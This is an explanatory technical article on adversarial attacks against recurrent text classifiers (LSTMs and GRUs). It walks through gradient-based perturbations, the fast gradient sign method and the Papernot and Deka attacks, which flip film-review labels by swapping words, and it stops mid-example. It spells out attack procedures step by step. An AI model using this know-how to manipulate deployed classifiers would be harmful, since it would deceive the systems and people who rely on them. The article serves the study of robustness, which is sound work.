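# Why LSTM and GRU text models are vulnerable to gradient-guided input perturbations

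## Recurrent text models, word embeddings and input perturbations

A recurrent neural network is a model for sequences. It reads a text one word at a time and, after each word, updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which carries information about earlier words forward. The two best-known kinds are the long short-term memory network (LSTM, 1997) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU, 2014). Both use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale how much of the old state the network keeps at each step and how much information from the new word it adds. Engineers adopted gates because recurrent networks without them are hard to train. In those networks, the training signal tends to shrink toward zero or grow uncontrollably as it passes back through the steps.

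Like other neural networks, gated ones can give a wrong answer when someone makes a small, well-chosen change to the input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) produced such examples for an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used the model's derivatives to choose replacement words that reversed its output.

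Transformers, which process all the words of a text in parallel, have since displaced recurrent networks in most language work, according to *ROTE* (2026). LSTMs and GRUs remain in use where memory or training data is limited. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) describes a GRU in production in Microsoft's SwiftKey phone keyboard. *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (Guan, Buzaaba and Fellbaum, 2026) found that an LSTM grammar parser had higher labelled accuracy than two large transformers on Swahili, Wolof and Xhosa, which each had fewer than 1,200 training sentences. Google's flood forecasting model also uses an LSTM, according to PreventionWeb.

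### From words to a prediction

Papernot and colleagues built a pipeline that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Its dictionary of 10,000 frequent words, plus one entry for everything else, turns each word into an integer. The integer selects a row of a table, and that row is the word's embedding, a vector of 128 real numbers. The four-word review "not bad at all" therefore enters the network as four vectors, $x_1$ to $x_4$, or 512 numbers in all.

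Training sets the values in the embedding table, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar rows, even when their meanings differ. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in an ordinarily trained LSTM classifier. Both adjectives go with the same nouns, and the model had learned to predict words before it learned to classify reviews.

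The network starts from a state of zeros and, at each word, computes a new state from the word's embedding and the previous state. The state after "not" differs from the state after "very", so the same embedding for "bad" produces a different result in each case. Word order and negation can therefore affect the output. Many text models are bidirectional, meaning they also run a second network from the last word to the first and join the two states.

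A classifier then turns the states into a prediction. Papernot and colleagues average the states after all the words, while Miyato and colleagues pass only the last state of their LSTM through a small additional layer. This choice affects how directly each word influences the output. With averaging, the state after "not" contributes to the output directly, whereas with the last state alone, the effect of "not" must persist through three more updates. Both models produce two scores, which a softmax function converts into probabilities that add up to 1. Scores of 1.2 for positive and 0.8 for negative give a probability of about 0.60 for positive. The probabilities depend only on the margin between the scores, here 0.4, and the label changes when the margin changes sign.

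### The three networks in one notation

The equations below use the notation of *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020), with minor changes to the letters. A matrix $U$ multiplies the previous hidden state, a matrix $W$ multiplies the current embedding, and $b$ is a vector of constants. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

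A vanilla RNN, the kind without gates, has one equation:

$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

Each step overwrites the whole state. The old state survives only so far as the product $U h_{t-1}$ carries it through the $\tanh$.

An LSTM carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and has three gates:

$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$
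$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(U_c h_{t-1} + W_c x_t + b_c) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate scales the old cell state, and despite the gate's name, a value near 1 keeps most of that state. The input gate scales the candidate, which is the new content from the current word. If one entry of the cell state is 2 and its candidate is −1, a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.1 give a new entry of 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, so the word has little effect. Swapping the two gate values gives 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The output gate then scales how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state, which the classifier and the next step's gates receive.

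A GRU does without the separate cell state and has two gates:

$$z_t = \sigma(U_z h_{t-1} + W_z x_t + b_z) \quad \text{(update gate)}$$
$$r_t = \sigma(U_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t + b_r) \quad \text{(reset gate)}$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W_h x_t + b_h) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$
$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Here an update gate near 1 keeps the old state, and one near 0 replaces it with the candidate. (Some papers swap $z$ and $1-z$.) The reset gate scales the old state before it enters the candidate, so when the reset gate is near 0, the candidate depends on the current word alone. The GRU's new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, which both lie between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. An LSTM's cell state can grow well beyond that range because its forget and input gates can both be near 1 at once.

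The embedding $x_t$ appears once in the equations of the vanilla RNN, three times in those of the GRU and four times in those of the LSTM. In a GRU or LSTM, changing the embedding of "bad" therefore changes both the new content and the gates that scale it, so an attacker's input helps determine how much it affects the state.

### Perturbations and their budget

A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ added to the input $x$, so that the network receives $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed, as measured by a chosen norm. The L2 norm is the vector's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For $\delta = (0.3, -0.4)$, the L2 norm is 0.5 and the L-infinity norm is 0.4, so this perturbation fits an L-infinity budget of 0.4 but exceeds an L2 budget of 0.4. An L-infinity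 budget lets every coordinate change by up to $\epsilon$ at once, whereas an L2 budget limits the coordinates' combined change.

A value of $\epsilon$ means little unless one knows the scale of the embeddings and whether the bound applies to a single word or the entire text. Miyato and colleagues concatenate all the embeddings of a text and bound the perturbation of the resulting vector. They also rescale the embeddings before perturbing them, because otherwise the model could learn embeddings with such large norms that a perturbation of any fixed size would have little effect.

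Text research took perturbation budgets from work on images, where their meaning is clear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that a digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Embeddings have no such threshold because readers never see them. Readers see words, and *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), stresses that even a one-word change is visible and may alter the meaning. An adversarial example must leave the correct answer unchanged. Replacing "not" with "quite" in the example review does not produce one, because the review becomes negative and a classifier is right to switch its answer.

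### Moving an embedding and replacing a word

An embedding perturbation is continuous, so it can shift the vector for "bad" by any amount in any direction in the 128-dimensional embedding space. A word substitution can only replace that vector with another of the 10,001 rows in the embedding table, and a vector that falls between rows does not represent any word. An attacker who can only submit text is therefore limited to substitutions. Miyato and colleagues present training on perturbed embeddings as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defence, because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to a word and an adversary presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

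Measuring embedding perturbations can show that a model is robust to some word replacements. If no perturbation of the embedding of "bad" with an L2 norm up to $\epsilon$ changes the label, then no replacement word whose embedding lies within distance $\epsilon$ can change it either. But a perturbation that changes the label does not guarantee that a suitable replacement word exists, because the perturbed embedding may match no row in the embedding table, or only the row of a word that would ruin the sentence.

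What an attacker can change is also separate from what an attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only its outputs. An attacker with a copy of the weights can compute all the derivatives privately and still be able to submit only text to the target model. Papernot and colleagues worked under roughly these conditions. They had full access to the derivatives but changed only whole words.

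### Input gradients and the first-order approximation

Each training step uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) with respect to every weight, over a batch of labelled reviews. The weights then move slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the embeddings of one review while the weights stay fixed. An attacker uses this gradient to move the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss.

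The training gradient and the input gradient differ in size as well as purpose. For example, an LSTM with 128-number embeddings and a 128-number hidden state has 131,584 weights, and the training gradient has an entry for each. The input gradient of "not bad at all" has 512 entries, 128 for each word, and applies only to that review. Calculating the entries for the early words requires working back through every later update of the hidden state.

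What makes the input gradient useful is a first-order approximation. Write $S(x)$ for the margin between the two scores and $g$ for its gradient at $x$. For a small perturbation,

$$S(x + \delta) \approx S(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

where $g \cdot \delta$ means: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, that the margin is 0.4 in favour of positive, and that the gradient at the word "bad" is $g = (3, -4)$. Raising the first number raises the margin, and raising the second lowers it faster. Under an L2 budget of 0.1 the most harmful perturbation points straight against the gradient: $\delta = (-0.06, 0.08)$. The predicted change is −0.18 − 0.32 = −0.5, the margin falls to −0.1, and the label becomes negative. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.1 both coordinates can move by the full amount, $\delta = (-0.1, 0.1)$, and the predicted change is −0.7.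 (In general the largest change is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, which is its length for L2 and the sum of its absolute entries for L-infinity.) Now take $\delta = (0.08, 0.06)$. It has the same length as the first perturbation, and its predicted effect is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

The third case explains why random noise makes a poor attack. Miyato and colleagues observe that in a high-dimensional space an average noise vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it has nearly no first-order effect. In their experiments, training on gradient-chosen perturbations gave lower test error than training on random ones of comparable size, in every variant they compared. The experiments measured accuracy on clean reviews, not resistance to attack, but the results are consistent with this geometric explanation.

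In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used the L-infinity perturbation in an attack called the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every input coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Miyato and colleagues use the L2 counterpart on embeddings.

The linear approximation is accurate only near the starting point. For a network with a single state entry, $h = \tanh(2x)$, the gradient at $x = 0$ is 2. For a step of 0.1, the predicted increase in $h$ is 0.2 and the actual increase is 0.197. For a step of 1, the predicted increase is 2 but the actual increase is only 0.96. A word substitution can be a similarly large step, because the attacker has to move from one row of the embedding table to another. The attacker can still use the gradient to choose which word to try, but the substitution may not have the predicted effect.

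### Gates, embeddings or neural networks in general

The first-order argument requires only a differentiable score and an input that can be changed, so it also applies to models without gates. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to a handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden layer, gates or word embeddings. At an L-infinity budget of 0.25, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, the classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images. Gates and embeddings are therefore not necessary for this kind of weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to many models responding too linearly to their inputs, and they include LSTMs among the networks designed to behave this way because near-linear models are easier to train. Their experiments used image classifiers, so this explanation was a conjecture for LSTMs.

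Even if LSTMs and GRUs share a cause of vulnerability with other neural networks, their particular design could still matter a great deal. Gates might preserve the effect of an altered word over many later words, where a vanilla RNN would lose it, or they might block it. The embedding table might give an attacker hundreds of coordinates to change but few real words in the direction of the change. Are LSTMs and GRUs vulnerable because of their gates, their embeddings, or properties they share with neural networks generally?

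Most mathematical work on gates addresses problems other than input perturbations. Can and colleagues, for instance, analyse how gates shape the step from one state to the next to explain why gated networks are easier to train. They study networks with random weights, before any training, and leave aside the effects of a changing input. An attacker works with a trained network and a particular sentence, so finding out how far the theory applies requires attacking such a network.

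## How gradients through time show an attacker what to change

A recurrent network applies the same step to every word and feeds each state back into itself, so a diagram of the network contains a loop. The loop complicates computing the input gradient, because the chain rule multiplies derivatives along the paths from an input to the output, and a path that goes round a loop has no end. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced a derivative-based attack only for networks without loops. A year later, Papernot and colleagues adapted it to recurrent networks using unfolding, a technique that engineers already used in training.

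### Unfolding the network

Unfolding a network means drawing a separate copy of its step for each word. "Not bad at all" needs four copies, all with the same weights. The copy for "not" receives the embedding $x_1$ and a state of zeros, and passes $h_1$ to the copy for "bad", which also receives $x_2$, and so on. The result has no loop, so it is an ordinary layered network with one layer per word, except that each layer takes in a new embedding. Unfolding is exact because the length of the text is known.

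Two matrices describe what happens at each step. The state Jacobian $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. The matrix $B_t = \partial h_t / \partial x_t$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the current word's embedding. For the vanilla RNN,

$$J_t = D_t U, \qquad B_t = D_t W,$$

where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are $1 - h_t^2$, the slope of the $\tanh$ at each unit. In an LSTM, $h_t$ and $c_t$ both pass to the next step, so the state in these formulas is the two vectors joined together. With 128 units, $J_t$ is then a 256 × 256 matrix, and its entries include the effect of the old state on every gate.

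### The gradient for one word

Suppose that the classifier uses only the last state, $h_n$. The margin between its two scores is $S = v \cdot h_n$ plus a constant, where $v$ is the difference between the readout weights of the two classes. (For an LSTM, $v$ has zeros in the positions of the cell state.) Changing the embedding of word $i$ changes $h_i$, which changes $h_{i+1}$, and so on to $h_n$. The chain rule gives

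$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = v^\top J_n J_{n-1} \cdots J_{i+1} B_i$$

The gradient for "bad" in the four-word review is $v^\top J_4 J_3 B_2$. The gradient for the final word, "all", is $v^\top B_4$, which contains no state Jacobian.

Reading the formula from right to left, $B_i$ converts a small change in the embedding into a change in the state, each $J$ carries that change forward by one word, and $v^\top$ converts the result into a change in the margin. Backpropagation computes the product from left to right. It starts with the row vector $v^\top$, multiplies it by one state Jacobian at a time and, at each word, multiplies the current result by $B_i$ to get that word's gradient. One backward pass therefore gives the attacker the gradients for all the words.

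The same product of state Jacobians appears in the training gradient. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) wrote that gradient as a sum with one term per time step, because every step uses the same weights. Each term contains the Jacobians between its step and the step at which the network is scored. An input gradient has no such sum, since each word has its own embedding. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) derives the Jacobians for several gated networks and notes that they govern both how a disturbance spreads forward and how the gradient flows backward. Theory written to explain training can therefore be relevant to attacks, at least when perturbations are small enough for the first-order approximation to hold. It is most relevant to how fast the product shrinks or grows with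 the number of words.

### What mean pooling changes

Averaging the states after all the words is known as mean pooling. The margin is then $S = v \cdot \frac{1}{n}(h_1 + \dots + h_n)$ plus a constant. Word $i$ affects its own state and every later one, so its gradient has one term for each of them:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{n}\, v^\top \left( I + J_{i+1} + J_{i+2}J_{i+1} + \dots + J_n \cdots J_{i+1} \right) B_i$$

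The identity matrix $I$ represents the direct path from the state after word $i$ to the average. This part of the word's effect doesn't pass through any state Jacobian, so every word would keep a gradient of $v^\top B_i / n$ even if all the state Jacobians were zero.

A toy network with one-number states and embeddings shows the difference. Let every $J$ be 0.5 and let $v$ and every $B$ be 1.

| Word | Gradient, last state only | Gradient, mean pooling |
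|---|---|---|
| not | 0.125 | 0.469 |
| bad | 0.25 | 0.438 |
| at | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| all | 1 | 0.25 |

With the last state alone, the final word has eight times the influence of the first. With mean pooling, the first word has more influence than the final one, because an early word contributes to more of the averaged states. In a 71-word review with the same values, the first word's gradient would be about $10^{-21}$ with the last state alone and 0.028 with mean pooling. Mean pooling would reduce the final word's gradient from 1 to 0.014, because the average divides each state's contribution by 71.

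Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, measured how gradients shrink with distance in bidirectional LSTMs, where words in the middle are far from both readouts. They trained the networks on film reviews of more than 100 words and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at each position. After the first 500 reviews, the gradient near the middle was around $10^{-6}$ in the network without pooling, whereas in the pooled networks it was nearly the same at every position. The gap narrowed slowly with further training. When an unpooled network trained on only 1,000 reviews reached 95% accuracy on them, its gradient in the middle was still about 0.005 times its gradient at the end.

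These figures come from training, but Maini and colleagues also altered inputs to trained networks. Replacing short runs of words with the unknown-word entry affected the unpooled network most when the runs were near either end of the text. The pooled networks showed no such bias. Maini and colleagues also added random Wikipedia sentences to film reviews, and the unpooled network lost more accuracy when the sentences were on both sides of the review than when they were on one side. Mean pooling also did badly, and they suspect this is because it weights every state equally. It gives irrelevant words a direct path to the output too. Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each state entry over the whole text, was more resistant.

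### From a gradient to a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method uses the entire gradient at once. Applied to the embeddings, with $L$ for the loss, it sets

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

For a two-class model, raising the loss on the correct label is the same as lowering the margin in its favour, so the signs of the loss gradient are the opposite of those of $\partial S / \partial x$. Taking the sign discards the size of each entry, so a word whose gradient has shrunk to a millionth of another's moves just as far, although moving it has almost no effect on the output.

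The method does not depend on the network's structure. Papernot and colleagues point out that it works with recurrent connections as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. It remains a standard baseline for sequential data. *GENADA* (2026), which is about attacks on time-series classifiers, uses both it and an iterative version. The iterative version takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and clips the total change in every coordinate to $\epsilon$. Recomputing helps when the gradient changes along the way, as it does in a network built from $\tanh$ and $\sigma$ functions.

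Goodfellow and colleagues saw the method's success as evidence that networks are too linear, meaning that the gradient changes little between an input and its adversarial counterpart. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on networks whose output consists of linear pieces. If it were right, the two inputs should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. LSTMs and GRUs have smooth curves instead of linear pieces, so the result does not transfer directly, but it does show that a gradient can give an attacker a useful direction even where the network is far from linear.

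The Jacobian-based method, which its inventors call the forward derivative, differentiates the network's outputs instead of its loss, producing a table with one derivative for every pair of input and output. The attacker uses the table to choose a few inputs and changes those by a large amount, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every input slightly. In 2015, for example, Papernot and colleagues pushed images toward a chosen class by looking for pixels that would raise that class's score and lower the combined score of the others. They ranked pixels by the product of the two effects and discarded any pixel if either effect had the wrong sign. Few single pixels passed this test, so in practice they searched for pairs. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

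"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" gives a small example of how derivatives help an attacker choose inputs. A network with two inputs was trained to compute the logical AND of their rounded values. At (1, 0.37) its output was 0.11, which is correct because 0.37 rounds to 0. At (1, 0.43) its output was 0.95, though the correct answer is still 0. The derivative is large in this narrow region and small where either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a slight change will be enough.

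Changing a few inputs a lot suits text better than changing all of them slightly, because replacing a word moves one embedding a long way and leaves the others unchanged.

### Reversing film reviews with an LSTM

For their experiment on text, Papernot and colleagues trained their mean-pooled LSTM on a little over 2,000 film reviews and kept 500 for testing. The model classified 100% of the training reviews correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, so it had partly memorised its training data.

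With only two classes, the attacker needs no elaborate scoring of inputs, because lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other. The difficulty is that only 10,001 embeddings exist, and the gradient will almost never point exactly at one of them. The attack deals with this as follows:

1. Record the label that the network gives to the original review.
2. Select a word in the review.
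3. Take the derivatives of the current class's score with respect to that word's embedding and keep only their signs, which gives 128 pluses and minuses.
4. For each word in the dictionary, work out the displacement from the current embedding to that word's embedding. Choose the word whose displacement comes closest to having the opposite sign to the derivative in every coordinate.
5. Make the replacement and run the network again. If the label has not changed, return to step 2.

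The rule in step 4 counts how many coordinates move in the right direction but ignores how much each movement changes the score, so it can select the less effective word. Suppose that an embedding has three coordinates and that the derivatives of the current class's score are (3, −4, 1). To lower the score, a replacement should have a smaller first coordinate, a larger second one and a smaller third one. Word A would move the embedding by (−0.5, 0.1, −0.2), which is right in all three coordinates. Word B would move it by (−0.9, 1.0, 0.1), which is right in only the first two. The rule selects A, but the first-order approximation predicts a change of −1.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −2.1 for A and −2.7 − 4.0 + 0.1 = −6.6 for B, which is about three times as large. Later attacks use other rules for choosing words.

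The attack reversed the label of all 2,000 training reviews. It replaced an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average review's 71.06 words. The number of replacements is more informative than the success rate, because the procedure sets no limit on replacements and stops only when the label changes. The procedure does not specify how to select the word in step 2, and it takes the derivatives at the original review even after several words have changed. A better selection rule or updated derivatives might have reduced the number of replacements.

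Papernot and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The attack replaced "I" with "Excellent" and left the rest unchanged, and the network then classified the review as positive. They observe that the attack tends to insert words with strongly positive connotations.

### A vanilla RNN with synthetic sequences

In their second experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained a small vanilla RNN to predict an output at every step. They generated 100 pairs of input and output sequences, each ten steps long, with five input values and three output values per step. They made each output correlate strongly with the input one or two steps earlier.

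Here the attacker wants to change particular outputs without changing the rest. The Jacobian shows which inputs have a large derivative for the target output and small derivatives for the others. In the published example, changing one input value at step 4 and another at step 6 altered the two targets, an output value at step 5 and another at step 8. The gaps of one and two steps match the correlations built into the data, so the relevant gradients passed through only one or two state Jacobians. Papernot and colleagues present the result as qualitative and leave measurement to future work.

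### What the two experiments leave open

The review experiment showed that an attacker who has an LSTM's weights can use derivatives of the unfolded network to reverse its output by changing words. It provides much weaker evidence about why the LSTM is vulnerable or how vulnerable it is on new text.

All the attacked reviews came from the training set. The network had learned them perfectly, so unfamiliar reviews could be easier or harder to attack. Training increases the margin on memorised reviews, which should make their labels harder to reverse, but an overfitted network may also react strongly to individual words that happened to be common in positive or negative training reviews. Papernot and colleagues also do not report how many random replacements would have reversed the same labels, so it is hard to separate the gradient's contribution from the effect of replacing an eighth of a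 review.

The altered reviews are also doubtful adversarial examples. A person would probably still read the "Excellent" review as negative, though ungrammatical. But nine strongly positive words in a longer review could make its real opinion unclear, in which case a changed label is not clearly a mistake. Papernot and colleagues did not ask people to judge the results, and they say future work should address grammar and meaning.

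Mean pooling is the most important limitation on what the experiment shows about gates. It gives each word's state a direct path to the output, so the word "Excellent" can affect the output even if its effect doesn't last through the rest of the sentence. The attack might have succeeded even if the LSTM had retained nothing of each word after processing it. The paper doesn't test the role of long gradient paths, which would require comparing the same LSTM with and without pooling, or computing how much of each word's gradient comes from the direct term. It also doesn't compare gated and ungated networks on the same task, since the LSTM classified reviews and the vanilla RNN predicted synthetic numbers.

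### Perturbing each input as it arrives

An attacker who unfolds the network needs the whole sequence to compute the gradient for word $i$, because that gradient includes the Jacobians of all the later words. This method therefore can't alter speech as someone talks. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) avoids this limitation by treating the attack as a control problem. In control theory, a controller steers a system, such as an aircraft, by choosing an input at each moment based on the system's current state. Here the system is the network, its state is $h_t$, and the control input is the perturbation.

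The attacker first needs a function $V$ of the hidden state that falls as the network settles on the correct class. At each step, the attacker then chooses the perturbation that raises $V$ fastest. In the notation used above,

$$\delta_t = \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla V(h_{t-1})^\top B_t \right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the perturbation and $h_{t-1}$ is the state that earlier perturbations have already affected. The attacker still needs the network's weights, but the row vector $v^\top J_n \cdots J_{i+1}$ has gone. In its place is $\nabla V$, which depends only on the current state. The attack is therefore greedy: it takes the best immediate step without accounting for what later words will do to it. On one test signal, Deka and colleagues compared it with a perturbation optimised over the full sequence. The two changed sign at about the same moments, and both made the network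 give the wrong class with high confidence.

A second version does not use $V$ and pushes the perturbed state away from the state the original input would have produced. If $e$ is the gap between the two states, the perturbation solves $\delta = \alpha \bar{B}^\top e$, where $\bar{B}$ is the average of $B$ over the inputs between the original and the perturbed one. Because $\bar{B}$ depends on $\delta$, the attacker has to solve the equation by repeated substitution. For small perturbations, the solution points in the direction of $B^\top e$, which again requires derivatives from only one step.

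#### Conditions for a perturbation to exist

Deka and colleagues also prove when such a perturbation must exist. They approximate the network by a continuous-time system in which the gap obeys

$$\frac{de}{dt} = A e + \bar{B} \delta$$

Here $A$ describes how the gap would change without further perturbation. The condition uses the matrix measure $\mu(M)$, defined as the limit of $(\lVert I + \theta M \rVert - 1)/\theta$ as $\theta$ falls to zero. It bounds the growth rate of a system driven by $M$ and, unlike a norm, can be negative. If $\mu(-A) < 0$ at all times and for every gap, then for any input there is a perturbation that makes the gap grow steadily. This means that any two different states drift apart by themselves, so the attacker only has to separate them slightly.

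For the version of the attack that updates $\delta$ continuously instead of solving for it at each moment, the proof also requires that $B^\top e$ be zero only when the gap is zero. Otherwise, the attacker cannot directly widen some gaps. Deka and colleagues call this condition mild when the state and the input have the same size. But in all four networks they attacked, the state has more entries than the input, so some non-zero gaps always violate the condition.

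The condition on $A$ is more demanding than it looks. For a vanilla RNN, Deka and colleagues give a sufficient version in terms of the weights. For every unit $i$ and every state with entries between −1 and 1,

$$\frac{1}{1 - \tanh^2(a_i)} + \sum_{j \neq i} |U_{ij}| < U_{ii}, \qquad a_i = (Uh + Wx + b)_i$$

No weights can satisfy this inequality for every such state. Some state always makes $|a_i|$ at least as large as $U_{ii}$, and there the first term is at least $1 + U_{ii}^2$, which exceeds $U_{ii}$. This is because the $\tanh$ confines the states to a bounded range, so they cannot all keep moving apart. The inequality can hold in part of that range. Where $a_i$ is near 0, the first term is close to 1, so $U_{ii} = 2$ is enough if the other weights in the row are small. The theorem is therefore best read as describing stretches during which a network amplifies differences. It also covers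 only the hidden states, which can move apart without crossing the boundary between two labels.

#### Results on four tasks

Deka and colleagues' experiments do not depend on those conditions. The researchers attacked two GRUs, a vanilla RNN and an LSTM, each on a different task.

| Task | Network | Accuracy before attack | Result of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sine waves by period | GRU, 2 state entries | About 97% | Changes of 0.15 per step reversed example signals from both classes |
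| Handwritten digits, read row by row | Vanilla RNN, 56 state entries | 96% | Accuracy of 61.34% with pixel changes of 0.05, and 12.83% with 0.2 |
| Physical activity from motion sensors | GRU, 50 state entries | 93.41% | Success rate from 20.97% (lying down) to 100% (sitting, standing) |
| Film reviews | LSTM, 64 hidden and 64 cell entries | 82.7% | Two published examples reversed |

In the activity results, vulnerability varied widely within a single network. The attack turned "sitting" into "standing" in 97.73% of cases, but never into "lying down". Sensor readings for sitting and standing are similar, so the two classes probably lie close together in the network's state space. The table can't be used to rank the architectures, because the tasks and input scales differ.

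On film reviews, the attacker again has to replace whole words. For each word, Deka and colleagues computed a perturbed embedding and used the language model GPT-2 to generate 20 replacements that fitted the preceding four words. They then chose the replacement closest to the original word from those that lay roughly in the direction of the perturbation. The attack goes through the review once, from start to finish. In one example, it changed the first "bad" to "fantastic" and the second to "forgive", left the third unchanged and replaced several other words. The network's prediction changed from 99.99% negative to 97.88% positive.

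Using a language model did not ensure that the altered reviews kept their meaning. In the other example, originally a positive review, the altered text calls the story "extremely flawed", so a negative label is arguably correct. Deka and colleagues concede that some replacements do not produce meaningful sentences, and they give no success rate for reviews. The text results are therefore weaker evidence than the sensor and digit results, where the changes were small and the success rates come from many inputs.

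Their attack shows that an attacker doesn't need to compute the long product of state Jacobians. The network still has to carry each disturbance forward, so if the classifier reads only the last state, a change to an early word matters only if its effect survives all the later updates. Deka and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the perturbed and original states can separate. This limit depends linearly on the derivatives with respect to the input and exponentially on those with respect to the previous state.

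## What gates do to a disturbance over later words

A vanilla RNN multiplies a small change in its state by the Jacobian $J_t = D_t U$ at each later word, so after 30 words the change has been multiplied 30 times. Even if each multiplication changes its size only slightly, the combined effect is usually large.

The table shows what happens to a change of size 1 in a network with a single state entry when every later word multiplies the change by the same factor. The factor of 0.98 represents an LSTM forget gate that stays at that value, counting only the direct path from one cell state to the next.

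| Factor per word | Size after 30 words | Size after 175 words | Natural logarithm of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.001 | about $10^{-17}$ | −0.223 |
| 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.03 | −0.020 |
| 1.1 | 17 | about 17.5 million | 0.095 |

A forget gate sets the factor directly. A vanilla RNN can also have a factor of 0.98, but keeping it there is hard because the factor is a fixed weight times the slope of the $\tanh$, and the slope changes with every word.

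The bottom row also shows the limits of the calculation. The product of Jacobians gives the growth of a vanishingly small change. The state entries of a vanilla RNN stay between −1 and 1, so a disturbance can grow 17.5 million times only if it starts out minuscule. A larger one stops growing when it reaches the edges of that range.

### Lyapunov exponents

The last column of the table is a Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of how fast small disturbances grow or shrink in a dynamical system. For a network with many state entries, the largest exponent is

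$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \lVert J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_2 \rVert$$

where the double bars denote the most that the product can stretch any vector. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, defines a whole set of exponents in this way, one for each singular value of the product. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions.) A disturbance in a direction with a positive exponent grows exponentially, and one in a direction with a negative exponent dies out. If the exponent is close to zero, the disturbance can last for many words. The input gradient contains the same product, so the exponents also determine how quickly a word's gradient changes with its distance from the end of the text.

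The largest exponent of a gated network can be positive or negative, depending on the network's weights and inputs. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proves two theorems for vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. If a network settles into a stable fixed point or a repeating cycle, the product of Jacobians shrinks exponentially to zero. If its dynamics are chaotic, meaning roughly that nearby states separate exponentially while staying within a bounded region, the product grows without limit from almost every starting point that leads into that region.

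A text classifier receives a different input at every step, which makes it harder to define a single growth rate for a disturbance. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, draw on mathematical theory under which inputs have the same exponents if they all come from one stable distribution. They computed the exponents of LSTMs that were learning to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, using ten sequences of 100 characters each. The exponents changed rapidly in the first few passes through the training data and then stayed close to their final values. The researchers wanted to predict how well training would go, but the method would work equally well on a classifier that someone planned to attack.

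An exponent is a long-run average, however, and reviews are short. Suppose that a network with two state entries has the same Jacobian at every word:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

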